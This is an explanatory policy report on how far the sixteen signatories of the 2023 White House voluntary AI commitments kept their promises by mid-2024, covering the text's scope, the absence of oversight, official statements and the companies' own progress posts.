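# One-year reviews of the 2023 White House AI commitments (July 2024)

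## What had the companies promised, and who was supposed to check?

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises about safety, security and trust that seven American AI companies made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. Nine more companies had signed by 26 July 2024. The promises range from testing new models for dangerous abilities to using AI against cancer and climate change, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Around the first anniversary, the White House, journalists, senators, outside experts and the companies themselves gave accounts of how far the signatories had kept the promises. Those accounts are hard to judge without knowing what the companies signed, which in places committed them to less than the announcement suggested.

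The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap, calling them "an important bridge to government action" when it announced the second group of signatories. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and there was no other end date.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. Commitments 1 and 2 come under safety, 3 and 4 under security, and 5 to 8 under trust. Commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 apply only to models "within scope", meaning new models above a certain level of ability.

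1. Red-team new models, in-house and with independent experts. Red-teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The companies promised it for all major public releases within scope. Testers were to look at whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to get, whether it helps with cyberattacks, what it can do with tools and physical systems, whether it can copy itself, and whether it is biased. The companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly.

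2. Share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In practice this meant setting up or joining a forum that works on common safety standards.

3. Protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run it. The companies would give access only to staff whose jobs require it, keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats.

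4. Give outsiders a reason to report flaws. A company could offer prizes or contests, or extend an existing bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) to its AI systems. Unsafe behaviour by a model counts as a flaw here, as well as ordinary security holes.

5. Help people tell whether audio or visual content came from AI. Watermarking hides a mark in the content; provenance data is an attached record of where the content came from. A company could use either or both, and also had to build a tool for checking whether a given item came from its own system. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

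6. Publish a report on each significant new model within scope. It should cover the model's abilities and limits, its appropriate and inappropriate uses, the safety evaluations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies can withhold details of dangerous abilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. Much of this material usually goes into a model card, a published description of a model's abilities, limits, intended uses and test results.

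7. Prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The detailed text adds empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research and protecting children.

8. Develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. The companies also agreed to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology.

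Readers of the announcement were most likely to misunderstand Commitment 5. The White House's plain-language summary referred to users knowing when "content" is AI-generated, and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) listed text among what the companies would mark. The detailed version covers only audio and visual content, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* for the research organisation GovAI, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot's written answers.

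The commitments also differ a lot in how easy they are to check. It is easy to confirm that a bug bounty exists, but whether a company "prioritises" research on societal risk, as commitment 8 asks, is much closer to a matter of opinion, and a large AI company would find that commitment difficult to break. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored all the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Because the text gave no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, they broke it up into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own.

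### Who signed

The first seven companies to make the commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection, the least known of them, was a start-up with a chatbot called Pi.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This group was more mixed. Cohere and Stability AI build generative models, but Nvidia is best known for chips, Scale AI for preparing training data, and Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce for software. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

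All the companies made commitments under the same eight headings, which suit some of them badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of commitment 3, which calls for tight security around model weights even from companies that mostly do not develop models. The White House seems to have noticed the problem, because it added a sentence to the September version of the text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), acknowledging that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI.

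### Which models counted

The more important change in September was to the scope clause. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In September the threshold became the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced.

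Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the July wording did not cover new models that were only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable. He also thought the first seven signatories included most of the companies able to build frontier models. That probably explains the change in wording, since the July version would not have covered any models from most of the September signatories.

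Inflection's models show the difference. In March 2024 the company released Inflection-2.5, which Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) put at just over 94% of GPT-4's average performance, against about 72% for the company's first model. The September wording would have covered Inflection-2.5 because it was a clear advance on Inflection's own earlier work. But Inflection had signed the July wording, which did not cover a model that fell short of GPT-4, and nothing in the September text extends the new wording to the first seven companies. So by its own figures, Inflection had no obligation to red-team the model under commitment 1 or to publish a report on it under commitment 6. The same is true of its predecessor, Inflection-2, which was not beyond the frontier either, since the company called it the second best language model in the world when it came out in November 2023.

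Both wordings cover Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, at least if one accepts Google's description. *Gemini* (2023) states that the model outperformed all current models, including PaLM 2. But that claim is open to argument, because the paper's comparison with GPT-4 depended on the testing method. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 by 90.0% to 87.3% when each model reasoned through a question many times and the testers looked for a consensus among its answers. When the models were instead shown five worked examples first, GPT-4 won by 86.4% to 83.7%.

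The smaller Gemini Pro is an even less clear case. It trailed GPT-4 on most of the text benchmarks, so the July wording excludes it. It did better than PaLM 2, Google's previous best model, on grade-school mathematics but worse on reading comprehension, so it is unclear whether it was "overall more powerful". Neither version of the text specifies how to measure power or who decides, so in practice the decision was left to the company releasing the model.

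The September wording is odd too, because it sets the bar at the best model a company has *produced*, released or not. Read literally, it would let a company with a stronger model in the laboratory release a weaker one that the commitments didn't cover, even if the weaker one beat everything else on the market. Presumably nobody intended this.

The White House loosened a few other phrases in September. Red-teaming and information sharing now had to be consistent with companies' "contractual obligations" as well as with privacy law, and the list of risks for testers to examine applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

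### Who was supposed to check

Neither text assigns anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Commitment 6 obliges a company to report on each model it releases, but no commitment obliges it to report on whether it has kept the other seven. There is also no auditor, deadline or standard form for the evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that no mechanism was created to monitor implementation, and they note that a company may well have kept a commitment without leaving any public trace. Commitment 3 is the obvious example, because a company has security reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights.

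Reporters questioned the oversight of the commitments on the first day. O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Axios found no metrics or benchmarks for judging the pledges, and reported that the White House could not give a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. Fist welcomed the commitments but wanted companies to have some way of proving they had met them, and thought this mattered most in security, where a measure can exist on paper without being done well enough to reduce the risk.

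The closest thing to oversight in the July 2023 announcement was the administration's statement that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The September announcement omitted this statement.

### The update promised for the end of 2023

Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI did promise to report back to the government, though on a narrower subject than the eight commitments. Microsoft (2023) published the promise in its own list of 14 commitments, dated 19 July, two days before the White House event. Under the second commitment, the four companies would work with federal agencies to find or set up a forum to recommend standards for evaluating AI safety and security. At the end of 2023 they would update the White House on progress towards those standards and on their plans for continuing the work.

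The update was about standards, and the companies owed it to the White House rather than to the public. Amazon, Inflection and Meta had no part in it, so it was not a promised progress report on the commitments as a whole.

Five days after the White House announcement, the same four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices in the most advanced models. No public copy of the promised update for the White House has come to light. OpenAI did not mention the promise when it announced the commitments. Google's undated *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI* covers all eight commitments but does not mention the update, and neither does the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from the summer of 2024. The companies may have delivered it privately, which would have been enough to keep the promise as Microsoft worded it.

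Microsoft also promised an annual transparency report on how it manages AI. That one was for the public, but it bound only Microsoft.

### The executive order

Mandatory reporting came separately, through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report to the federal government on their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. Until the Secretary set a different threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

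These reports overlapped with commitments 1 and 3, but they went to officials, so outsiders could not use them to check the companies. The reports were also short-lived, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note. Trump's own order of June 2026 returned to a voluntary approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain advanced models before releasing them to other trusted partners.

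## What did the White House say about the companies' progress in July 2024?

The White House said very little about the companies' progress. It appears to have published no review of the commitments for their first anniversary on 21 July 2024. Five days later it released a fact sheet with two sentences on the commitments and several pages on the work of federal agencies. Officials also commented on the companies' record to reporters and on a podcast, briefly and mostly favourably.

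### A progress report on federal agencies

President Biden's executive order, not the anniversary, determined the date of the July 2024 fact sheet. The order gave agencies 270 days from 30 October 2023 to finish one batch of tasks, which set a deadline of 26 July. In June, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that his team could not miss that deadline for a national security memorandum.

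No item in the White House fact sheet concerns whether a company kept a commitment, and Apple is the only signatory it names. All 19 items describe actions by federal agencies or the administration, from guidance on patents for AI inventions to a United Nations resolution. Five are on safety and security, two on bringing AI specialists into government, seven on innovation and five on American leadership abroad. The Washington Times (2024) accurately described the announcement as part of a progress report on the government's efforts to carry out the executive order. In the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, published a few months later, the Secretary of Commerce likewise reflected on the department's own work.

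Agencies' progress was much easier to report than companies' progress. The order assigned tasks to particular agencies and set deadlines, so officials could mark each task complete. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that nearly a dozen agencies had completed 17 directives, and Buchanan claimed "100% of deliverables on schedule" in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant*. The companies' commitments had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to monitor them.

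Even for the agencies, "complete" did not always mean that outsiders could see the result. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* identified three finished tasks with nothing public to show for them on the day:

- The national security memorandum had gone to the president. A White House spokesperson said the unclassified parts would come out, but gave no date.
- A Commerce Department report on AI models with publicly available weights had gone to the White House, and officials expected to publish the findings the following week. The fact sheet was open about this one, listing it as prepared and soon to be released.
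- Guidance for agencies on the data used to train AI systems did not appear to be available anywhere. The council responsible for it did not immediately answer FedScoop's request for a copy.

It is reasonable to count the task of delivering a memorandum to the president as complete once the president receives it. But readers had to take the administration's word for part of its record, much as they had to take the companies' word for theirs.

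### Apple's signature

The only company news in the fact sheet was that Apple had signed the commitments. The White House said this further cemented them as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Buchanan used almost the same phrase to Tech Brew, and said the signature followed naturally from Apple's June unveiling of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices.

These remarks are about how widely companies accept the commitments. Apple's signature doesn't show what the other 15 signatories had done since they signed, and Apple had no record to judge yet. Apple seems to have said little about signing. AFP's *Apple agrees to abide by White House AI safeguards* (2024) attributed the news to the White House and quoted nobody from the company.

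The fact sheet also does not specify which version of the text Apple signed. Apple presumably signed the September 2023 wording, like the eight companies before it. If it signed the July 2023 wording, which set the threshold at the industry frontier, the promises on red-teaming and public reports may not have applied to any of its models, because Apple was not known for frontier models.

### Agency work that bears on the commitments

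Several of the 19 items address the same problems as the commitments, so a reader could easily take them as signs that the commitments were working. The table lists the closest matches.

| Agency work in the fact sheet | Related commitments | What it leaves open about the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute on preventing misuse of powerful models | 1, 3 and 6 | Whether any company's testing, security and reporting would meet it |
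| Energy Department facilities for evaluating the safety of AI models | 1 | Whose models the department tested, and how they did |
| A global network of AI safety institutes | 2 | What the companies told governments and each other |
| A report on techniques for reducing the risks of AI-made content | 5 | How much of their own audio and images the companies mark |
| A $23 million programme on privacy-enhancing technology | 7 | How much privacy research the companies did themselves |

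The AI Safety Institute's guidance is the most relevant of these. The institute was a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to FedScoop's summary of the draft, the institute asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, manage that risk before deployment, manage the risk of theft, collect information about misuse afterwards and be transparent about these steps. The list would make a decent checklist for commitments 1, 3 and 6, which are rather vague.

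But the guidance was only a draft, open for comment until 9 September 2024, and no company could have followed it in the year after July 2023. Even a final version would only have described what developers should do. Checking whether Google or Meta did it would have required comparing the company's practice with the guidance, which the fact sheet doesn't do. The institute was probably not ready to make that comparison. Buchanan said in June that companies had promised the institute early access to their systems, and that the government would begin testing them that summer.

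One item did involve a request to companies, a May 2024 White House call to action against image-based sexual abuse, including AI-generated images of real people. Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, said in The Verge's *Biden's top tech adviser says AI is a 'today problem'* (2024) that she had been happy to see a response from the industry. She was praising company conduct, but the request was separate from the eight commitments and was also addressed to payment processors, which were not part of those commitments.

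### What officials said about the companies

The White House's only direct judgement in July 2024 came from a spokesperson, Robyn Patterson, in comments to MIT Technology Review for the magazine's own anniversary review. Patterson thanked the companies for their "progress" on the commitments and called for legislation. The statement was courteous and general, so it is hard to tell how the White House judged progress on any particular commitment.

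Earlier in the month, Patterson had commented in connection with a Washington Post story, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush the testing of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. Testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. A member of the team responsible told the paper that a week was enough, but that this was "just not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and had tested the model extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments.

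Patterson replied that leading companies had made commitments on independent testing and transparency, and that President Biden "expects they will meet" them. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) repeated the statement on 12 July and pointed out that ensuring this was now up to the companies alone. So nine days before the anniversary, the White House was still describing the commitments as something companies would meet in the future, and its reply did not address whether OpenAI had kept commitment 1. That would have been hard to decide, because commitment 1 requires red-teaming but sets no minimum time for it, so a rushed test may still count.

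Buchanan had been more specific on the Washington AI Network podcast of 19 June, a month before the anniversary. He in effect judged the companies' progress on commitments 5 and 6 separately.

He said the companies had made "really good progress" on watermarking and provenance and had delivered by substantially advancing the technology over the year. He mentioned C2PA, a technical standard for attaching provenance records to content. When the host asked who was doing it well, he declined to endorse particular products. Commitment 5 asks companies to use the technology, so advancing it would not by itself fulfill the commitment.

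Buchanan said that companies had published lengthy accounts of their testing every time they released a major system, and gave Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude as examples. He argued that anyone could read these reports and hold the companies to their word. But he was wrong about GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish its full report on that model until 8 August 2024, almost three months after the launch and seven weeks after the podcast.

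Senior White House staff also attended an anniversary event on 11 July, hosted by Washington AI Network (2024). Amazon's general counsel was the main guest, and a State Department envoy was on the panel. The organisers' account mentions "significant progress" since the commitments began but gives no examples.

Buchanan told Tech Brew that some things were beyond the White House's executive authority and that Congress would need to act, though he was not sure how much would happen in an election year. MeriTalk doubted that any of the more than 80 AI bills in Congress would pass that session. The Republican platform also promised to repeal the executive order. The White House had described the commitments as a bridge to government action, but by July 2024 it was not obvious that much action would follow.

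### Did mandatory reporting make a public review unnecessary?

One reasonable defence of the White House is that the commitments were a stopgap, and that stronger measures had partly replaced them by July 2024. The executive order let the Commerce Department use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to demand information from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models, according to its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

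Buchanan nearly made this argument on the podcast. He said the order held companies accountable for doing the safety tests and required them to hand over much more detailed information than they published. If officials could see the test results, they would have learned little from a scorecard based on company blog posts.

The survey answers would have told outsiders a lot, but the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore promised to keep everything that companies submitted confidential. There are good security reasons for this, but the public learned nothing more about whether a company had kept its promises.

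The reporting was also narrower than the commitments, with nothing on bug bounties, watermarking or research on societal risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in September 2024 that the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or computing clusters. Officials may well have learned about models still in development from the January survey. But the threshold left out most or all of the models in use, including those that signatories had released since making the commitments.

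There was also no regular reporting yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the January exercise a pilot survey. The bureau did not propose quarterly notifications until 9 September, more than six weeks after the fact sheet. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal based on a copy from mid-November, about two months before the executive order behind it was revoked.

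Buchanan acknowledged one of these limits, saying that the government had no legal authority to make companies disclose this kind of information to the public, and that whether it should have that authority was ultimately for Congress to decide. That is a fair answer to calls for compulsory disclosure, but the White House did not need new powers to review voluntary commitments. It could have read what the companies had published, asked each for a written account under the eight headings, and reported which ones replied. MIT Technology Review did roughly this with the first seven companies, without any legal authority over them.

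In July 2023, NPR (2023) reported that there was no exact outline for holding the companies accountable, but the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, promised to use "every lever" the government had. A public list of what each company had done would have been one of the easier levers to use.

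## What did the companies publish about their own progress?

By the end of 2024, at least five of the 16 signatories (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Anthropic) had published posts describing their work related to the commitments, and OpenAI had published something similar. Only Amazon published its post near the first anniversary. The posts contain many numbers, but most of these numbers measure what the companies did, and only a handful come close to measuring whether that work reduced a risk.

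### Who published what, and when

Google published first. Its document on the commitments is undated but refers to the White House event "in July", and Google later told the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, that it had shared a "comprehensive update" in the fall of 2023. The document therefore covers only a few months of work. It doesn't mention Gemini, probably Google's first model within the scope of commitments 1 and 6, so it doesn't show how Google treated such a model.

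Microsoft published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) on 1 May 2024, according to JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Microsoft had promised this annual report separately in July 2023. In the foreword, *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Microsoft executives Smith and Crampton described the report as going beyond the White House commitments. Microsoft organised the report around its own process for building and releasing AI applications.

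On 21 May, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices for an international AI summit in Seoul. In it, OpenAI mentions its "voluntary commitments" but not the White House.

Amazon published two pieces around the anniversary. *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* was a post for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS announced it on 10 July at its New York summit, as SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024) reported. On 22 July, the day after the anniversary, the company's general counsel, David Zapolsky, published an article on Amazon's website, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI* covered. Zapolsky named the White House commitments and claimed "significant progress" over the year, but he spent much of the article arguing for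 global alignment on AI rules.

Salesforce released a white paper on 23 September 2024, about a year after it signed the commitments in September 2023. The accompanying summary, *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024), has one entry for each commitment.

The latest was a page on voluntary commitments that Anthropic (2024) marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, although some of its content seems newer.

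| Post | Names the White House commitments? | Takes them one by one? | Closest thing to an outcome | Unfinished work admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, autumn 2023 | Yes | Yes | None | Tools for securing models still in development |
| Microsoft, 1 May 2024 | Yes | No | Problematic images in a test of one product fell from 12% to 3.6% | Still building capacity for external red-teaming |
| OpenAI, 21 May 2024 | No | No | Says its models are "significantly safer", without a figure | Needs stronger security and more time for testing |
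| Amazon, 10 July 2024 | No | No | A filter for customers blocks "up to 85%" of harmful content | None |
| Amazon, 22 July 2024 | Yes | No | None | None |
| Salesforce, 23 September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unsafe outputs from one feature fell by 35% | Only that "our work is not done" |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2024 | Only in a closing list | No | None for the risks of its own models | Some child-safety measures still in progress |

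A post is much more useful when it takes the commitments one by one, mainly because this exposes gaps that would go unnoticed in a general post about responsible AI. Under commitment 5, on marking AI-made content, Salesforce reports that its staff completed over 350 ethics reviews of AI products in a year, which led to more than 100 standard guardrails. That may well be valuable work, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether an image came from AI. Under commitment 6, Salesforce cites model cards for some of its predictive models, but the White House text it signed applies only to generative ones.

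By contrast, Anthropic grouped its work by theme and labelled each theme with the commitments it served, because it had signed up to eight sets of voluntary commitments by then. In these labels, Anthropic repeatedly cited a G7 code of conduct and two pledges from the Seoul summit, but never the July 2023 White House commitments, which appear only in a list at the end. This is an understandable way to avoid writing eight overlapping reports, but readers have to work out for themselves what Anthropic did about each White House commitment.

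### Amazon's July 2024 post against the eight commitments

Amazon's post of 10 July is the fullest account that any signatory is known to have published near the anniversary. Its author, AWS vice president Vasi Philomin, never mentions the White House, but he uses headings that echo the commitments, such as "society's greatest challenges". In July 2023 Amazon had welcomed a commitment to "internal and external adversarial-style testing", but the heading in the 2024 post is only "adversarial style testing".

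1. **Red-teaming.** Amazon reports that its language model Titan Text went through several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness. It doesn't say whether any of the testers were independent, whether anyone checked if the model could help with weapons, or what the testers found. On the other hand, Titan Text was probably out of scope. The July 2023 text listed Titan as part of the existing frontier, alongside GPT-4, and Amazon did not claim in the post that it had overtaken that frontier. So it may have done more testing than it had promised.

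2. **Information sharing.** Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which is the kind of body this commitment describes. It also joined the AI Safety Institute's consortium in February 2024 and is giving the institute $5 million in credits for Amazon's own cloud computing. Amazon had already announced the credits when it joined. They may help the institute to develop tests, but computing time is not information, and Amazon gives no example of a risk or an attack that it told anyone about.

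3. **Protecting model weights.** Nothing.

4. **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws.** Nothing.

5. **Marking AI-made content.** This is the best match. Every image from Amazon's Titan Image Generator carries an invisible watermark by default, and Amazon released a preview of a tool that checks an image for it. The commitment asks for both a mark and a way of checking it. Amazon says it designed the watermark to resist tampering, but not how often it survives.

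6. **Public reports on models.** Amazon published a service card, its version of a model card, for Titan Text Premier in May 2024, and had produced more than ten cards by July. It says they cover intended uses, limitations, design choices and advice on deployment. The commitment also asks for the results of adversarial testing, which are missing from that description.

7. **Research on societal risks.** Amazon had published or funded over 500 "research papers, studies, and scientific blogs" on responsible AI. It doesn't say over what period, or how many concern bias, privacy or other risks to society.

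8. **Society's greatest challenges.** Amazon's examples are customers. BrainBox AI built an assistant for managing energy use in buildings, and the drug company Gilead uses AWS to plan clinical studies. Amazon also aims to give free AI training to 2 million people by 2025, but it reports the target and not the number trained so far.

Anthropic also cites BrainBox on its page, crediting the company with cutting building operators' energy costs by up to 25%. BrainBox can use one signatory's cloud and another's model, so both can fairly cite it, but anyone adding up the signatories' contributions to society would count the same project twice.

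Amazon's silence on commitments 3 and 4 doesn't show that it broke them. The post was a selection of news for customers, and a large cloud company presumably protects its most valuable software. Zapolsky's later article also mentions neither subject. When the Brennan Center asked about each numbered commitment, Amazon replied in January 2025 that it encourages "reputable researchers" to report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI. This partly addresses commitment 4, though Amazon didn't mention a reward. On security, it described how it encrypts customers' data but again left out model weights.

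### What the figures can show

Figures such as the 500 papers and the $5 million can show that a programme exists and that a company put some effort into it, since a company that had ignored a commitment would struggle to produce them. But they don't measure whether a risk went down. Amazon's engineers may not have read those papers, for example, or changed how they build models because of them.

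For some figures, it isn't clear whether a higher number is better. Salesforce has put more than $18.9 million into its bug bounty programme, which could mean that it pays outsiders generously to look for flaws or that its products had a lot of flaws to find. It also ran 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, so outsiders did take part, but a single thorough exercise could be worth more than 19 quick ones.

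Many of the figures also include work from before the commitments. In autumn 2023, Google reported paying security researchers over $12 million "last year", meaning 2022, for finding flaws across all its products. Microsoft counted 33 notes on how its AI services work, going back to 2019. Amazon counted tens of thousands of staff hours of training from July 2023, when the commitments were made, but gave no starting date for its 500 papers or for the "over 70" tools and other offerings it had developed.

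Knowing when the work began would not show that the White House caused it. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the November 2024 election, treated the Google and Salesforce updates as some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to be more open. It added that the pledge might not have been the only reason the companies did the underlying work.

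Amazon, Salesforce and Microsoft each gave one figure that comes closer to measuring an outcome.

Amazon's account of its progress is the weakest. It says that Guardrails, a filter for AWS customers, blocks "up to 85%" of harmful content on top of a model's built-in protection. This figure is a best case, and Amazon gives neither an average nor a description of the test. The filter also works only if customers switch it on.

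Salesforce credits red-teaming with a 35% cut in toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from one marketing feature. This at least connects the testing to a result, but the summary doesn't include the starting rate. If ten in every hundred outputs were unsafe, the cut would leave between six and seven, which is still far too many, whereas ten in every million would have been little cause for worry even before the cut.

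Microsoft's figure is the best of the three because it comes with a baseline and an outside tester. The company asked NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, to try to make its image generator Designer illustrate false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Of the 275 images, 12% (33 images) contained problematic content. Microsoft then improved its filters and other safeguards and reran NewsGuard's problem prompts. The rate fell to 3.6%, or ten images if the total was still 275.

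Microsoft's retest is good evidence that it fixed most of the problems NewsGuard had found. It is weaker evidence that Designer became safer in general, because Microsoft reused prompts it had already seen fail, and somebody trying to make a deceptive image would use new ones. Microsoft also ran the retest itself. The company acknowledged that there was more work to do and that measuring this kind of risk in images at scale was still an open research question.

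The Amazon post includes no comparable figure for Amazon's watermark, such as the share of Titan images in which the company's tool still finds the mark after someone has cropped or compressed them.

### Comparing the posts on security and watermarking

A description can sometimes be better evidence than a number, most clearly for commitment 3. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of how they protect model weights, but Microsoft said that it encrypts the weights of pre-trained models in storage and in transit, and that it applies stricter access controls and monitoring to highly capable models. Anthropic reported using two-party controls, a check on each user's access, and multifactor authentication. It also said that independent assessors evaluate its security and that the resulting documents are available through an online portal.

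These details would be of little use to a thief, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why other companies were vaguer. Google wrote mostly about standards and tools that it was still developing. Salesforce mentioned stored access keys and legal approvals, but its summary includes no measure specifically for model weights. That may not matter much, since Salesforce mainly sells software built on top of models.

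Under Commitment 4, unsafe behaviour by a model counts as a flaw. Anthropic runs two bug bounty programmes, one for security vulnerabilities and one for model safety, and the second is what the commitment asks for, though Anthropic gave no payment figures. Salesforce's figure of $18.9 million is more impressive, but the company describes its programme as a way of preventing cybersecurity threats across its products. Google said it had expanded its programme to reward reports of vulnerabilities in its AI systems, which also fits the commitment well.

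The companies were most specific about commitment 5, perhaps because a watermark is a product feature they can announce. By the end of 2023, Microsoft was automatically attaching provenance records to images from Designer, Paint and, on its cloud, OpenAI's DALL-E 3. OpenAI added similar records to DALL-E 3 images and introduced a tool for identifying them. Google had launched a test version of SynthID, which watermarks images. It also listed a rule requiring election advertisers to disclose altered or AI-generated material, but that rule does not put a mark on the output of Google's own models.

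Anthropic said that the commitment to watermark audio and images did not apply to it because Claude produced only text. More companies could have said when a commitment did not apply to them, which would have been more informative than Salesforce's account of its ethics reviews.

### What the companies admitted

The admissions in these posts are mild and easy to miss. The most significant is in Microsoft's section on red-teaming. Microsoft wrote that it was "building external red teaming capacity" so that third parties could test highly capable models before release, consistent with its White House commitments. The arrangements were therefore still incomplete more than nine months after Microsoft had promised external red-teaming. The passage doesn't establish that Microsoft broke its promise, because that would require it to have released a model within scope without outside testing in the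 meantime.

Microsoft also acknowledged that neither watermarking nor provenance is sufficient alone and that "no disclosure method is foolproof". Buchanan praised the industry's progress on the same technology a month before the anniversary, but he included no such caveat in his remarks about what the companies had delivered.

OpenAI acknowledged that its practices would have to change for its next frontier model. It said it needed security that could eventually withstand attacks by sophisticated state actors, and "additional time for safety testing before major launches". OpenAI didn't say that past testing had been too short, but readers may have seen the remark differently in July, after the Washington Post's story about the rushed testing of GPT-4o. In its May post, OpenAI presented the same model as a success for red-teaming, with more than 70 external experts helping to assess its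 risks. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could have brought in many experts and still given them little time.

### The companies without a known progress post

The Brennan Center's letters to companies give some information about the other signatories, and show how hard the existing posts were to find. In December 2024 the centre asked companies for a statement on each numbered commitment and listed the documents it already had. For Amazon and Microsoft, the only item listed under the White House commitments was an initial press release. The centre had either missed Amazon's July 2024 posts and Microsoft's transparency report or decided that they did not count. It had found no materials on the White House commitments for Inflection, Palantir or Stability AI.

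Those three companies replied in January 2025, and Inflection's reply to the Brennan Center is more revealing than most of the public posts. Inflection went through all eight commitments and conceded, in effect, that it had not fully done what three of them describe:

- On commitment 1, it was "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models, 18 months after signing.
- On commitment 5, it did not yet have a formal watermarking system.
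- On commitment 6, it said it *planned* to publish regular reports on its systems' abilities and limits.

Inflection may not have broken any of these promises, because its models were probably outside the scope of commitments 1 and 6, and commitment 5 does not cover text. But Inflection didn't make that argument. For commitment 8, it described how it would assess large projects for society but didn't name any.

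The dates in the reply from Stability AI, which makes image generators, suggest a delay, though the company didn't admit to one. It signed the commitments in September 2023, hired its first chief information security officer in March 2024 and set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024. It also said it attaches provenance records to images and video made through its online interface. This doesn't cover images that people make by running its downloadable models on their own computers.

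Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, pointed out that most of the commitments were written for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and that this was not its business. For commitment 4, it cited a bug bounty programme from 2019. For commitment 1, it sent a guide to testing AI applications that used the example of a tool that summarises medical records for nurses changing shifts. The guide lists sensible things to measure, including nursing errors and patients' well-being, but the tool was still in development and the guide contains no measurements.

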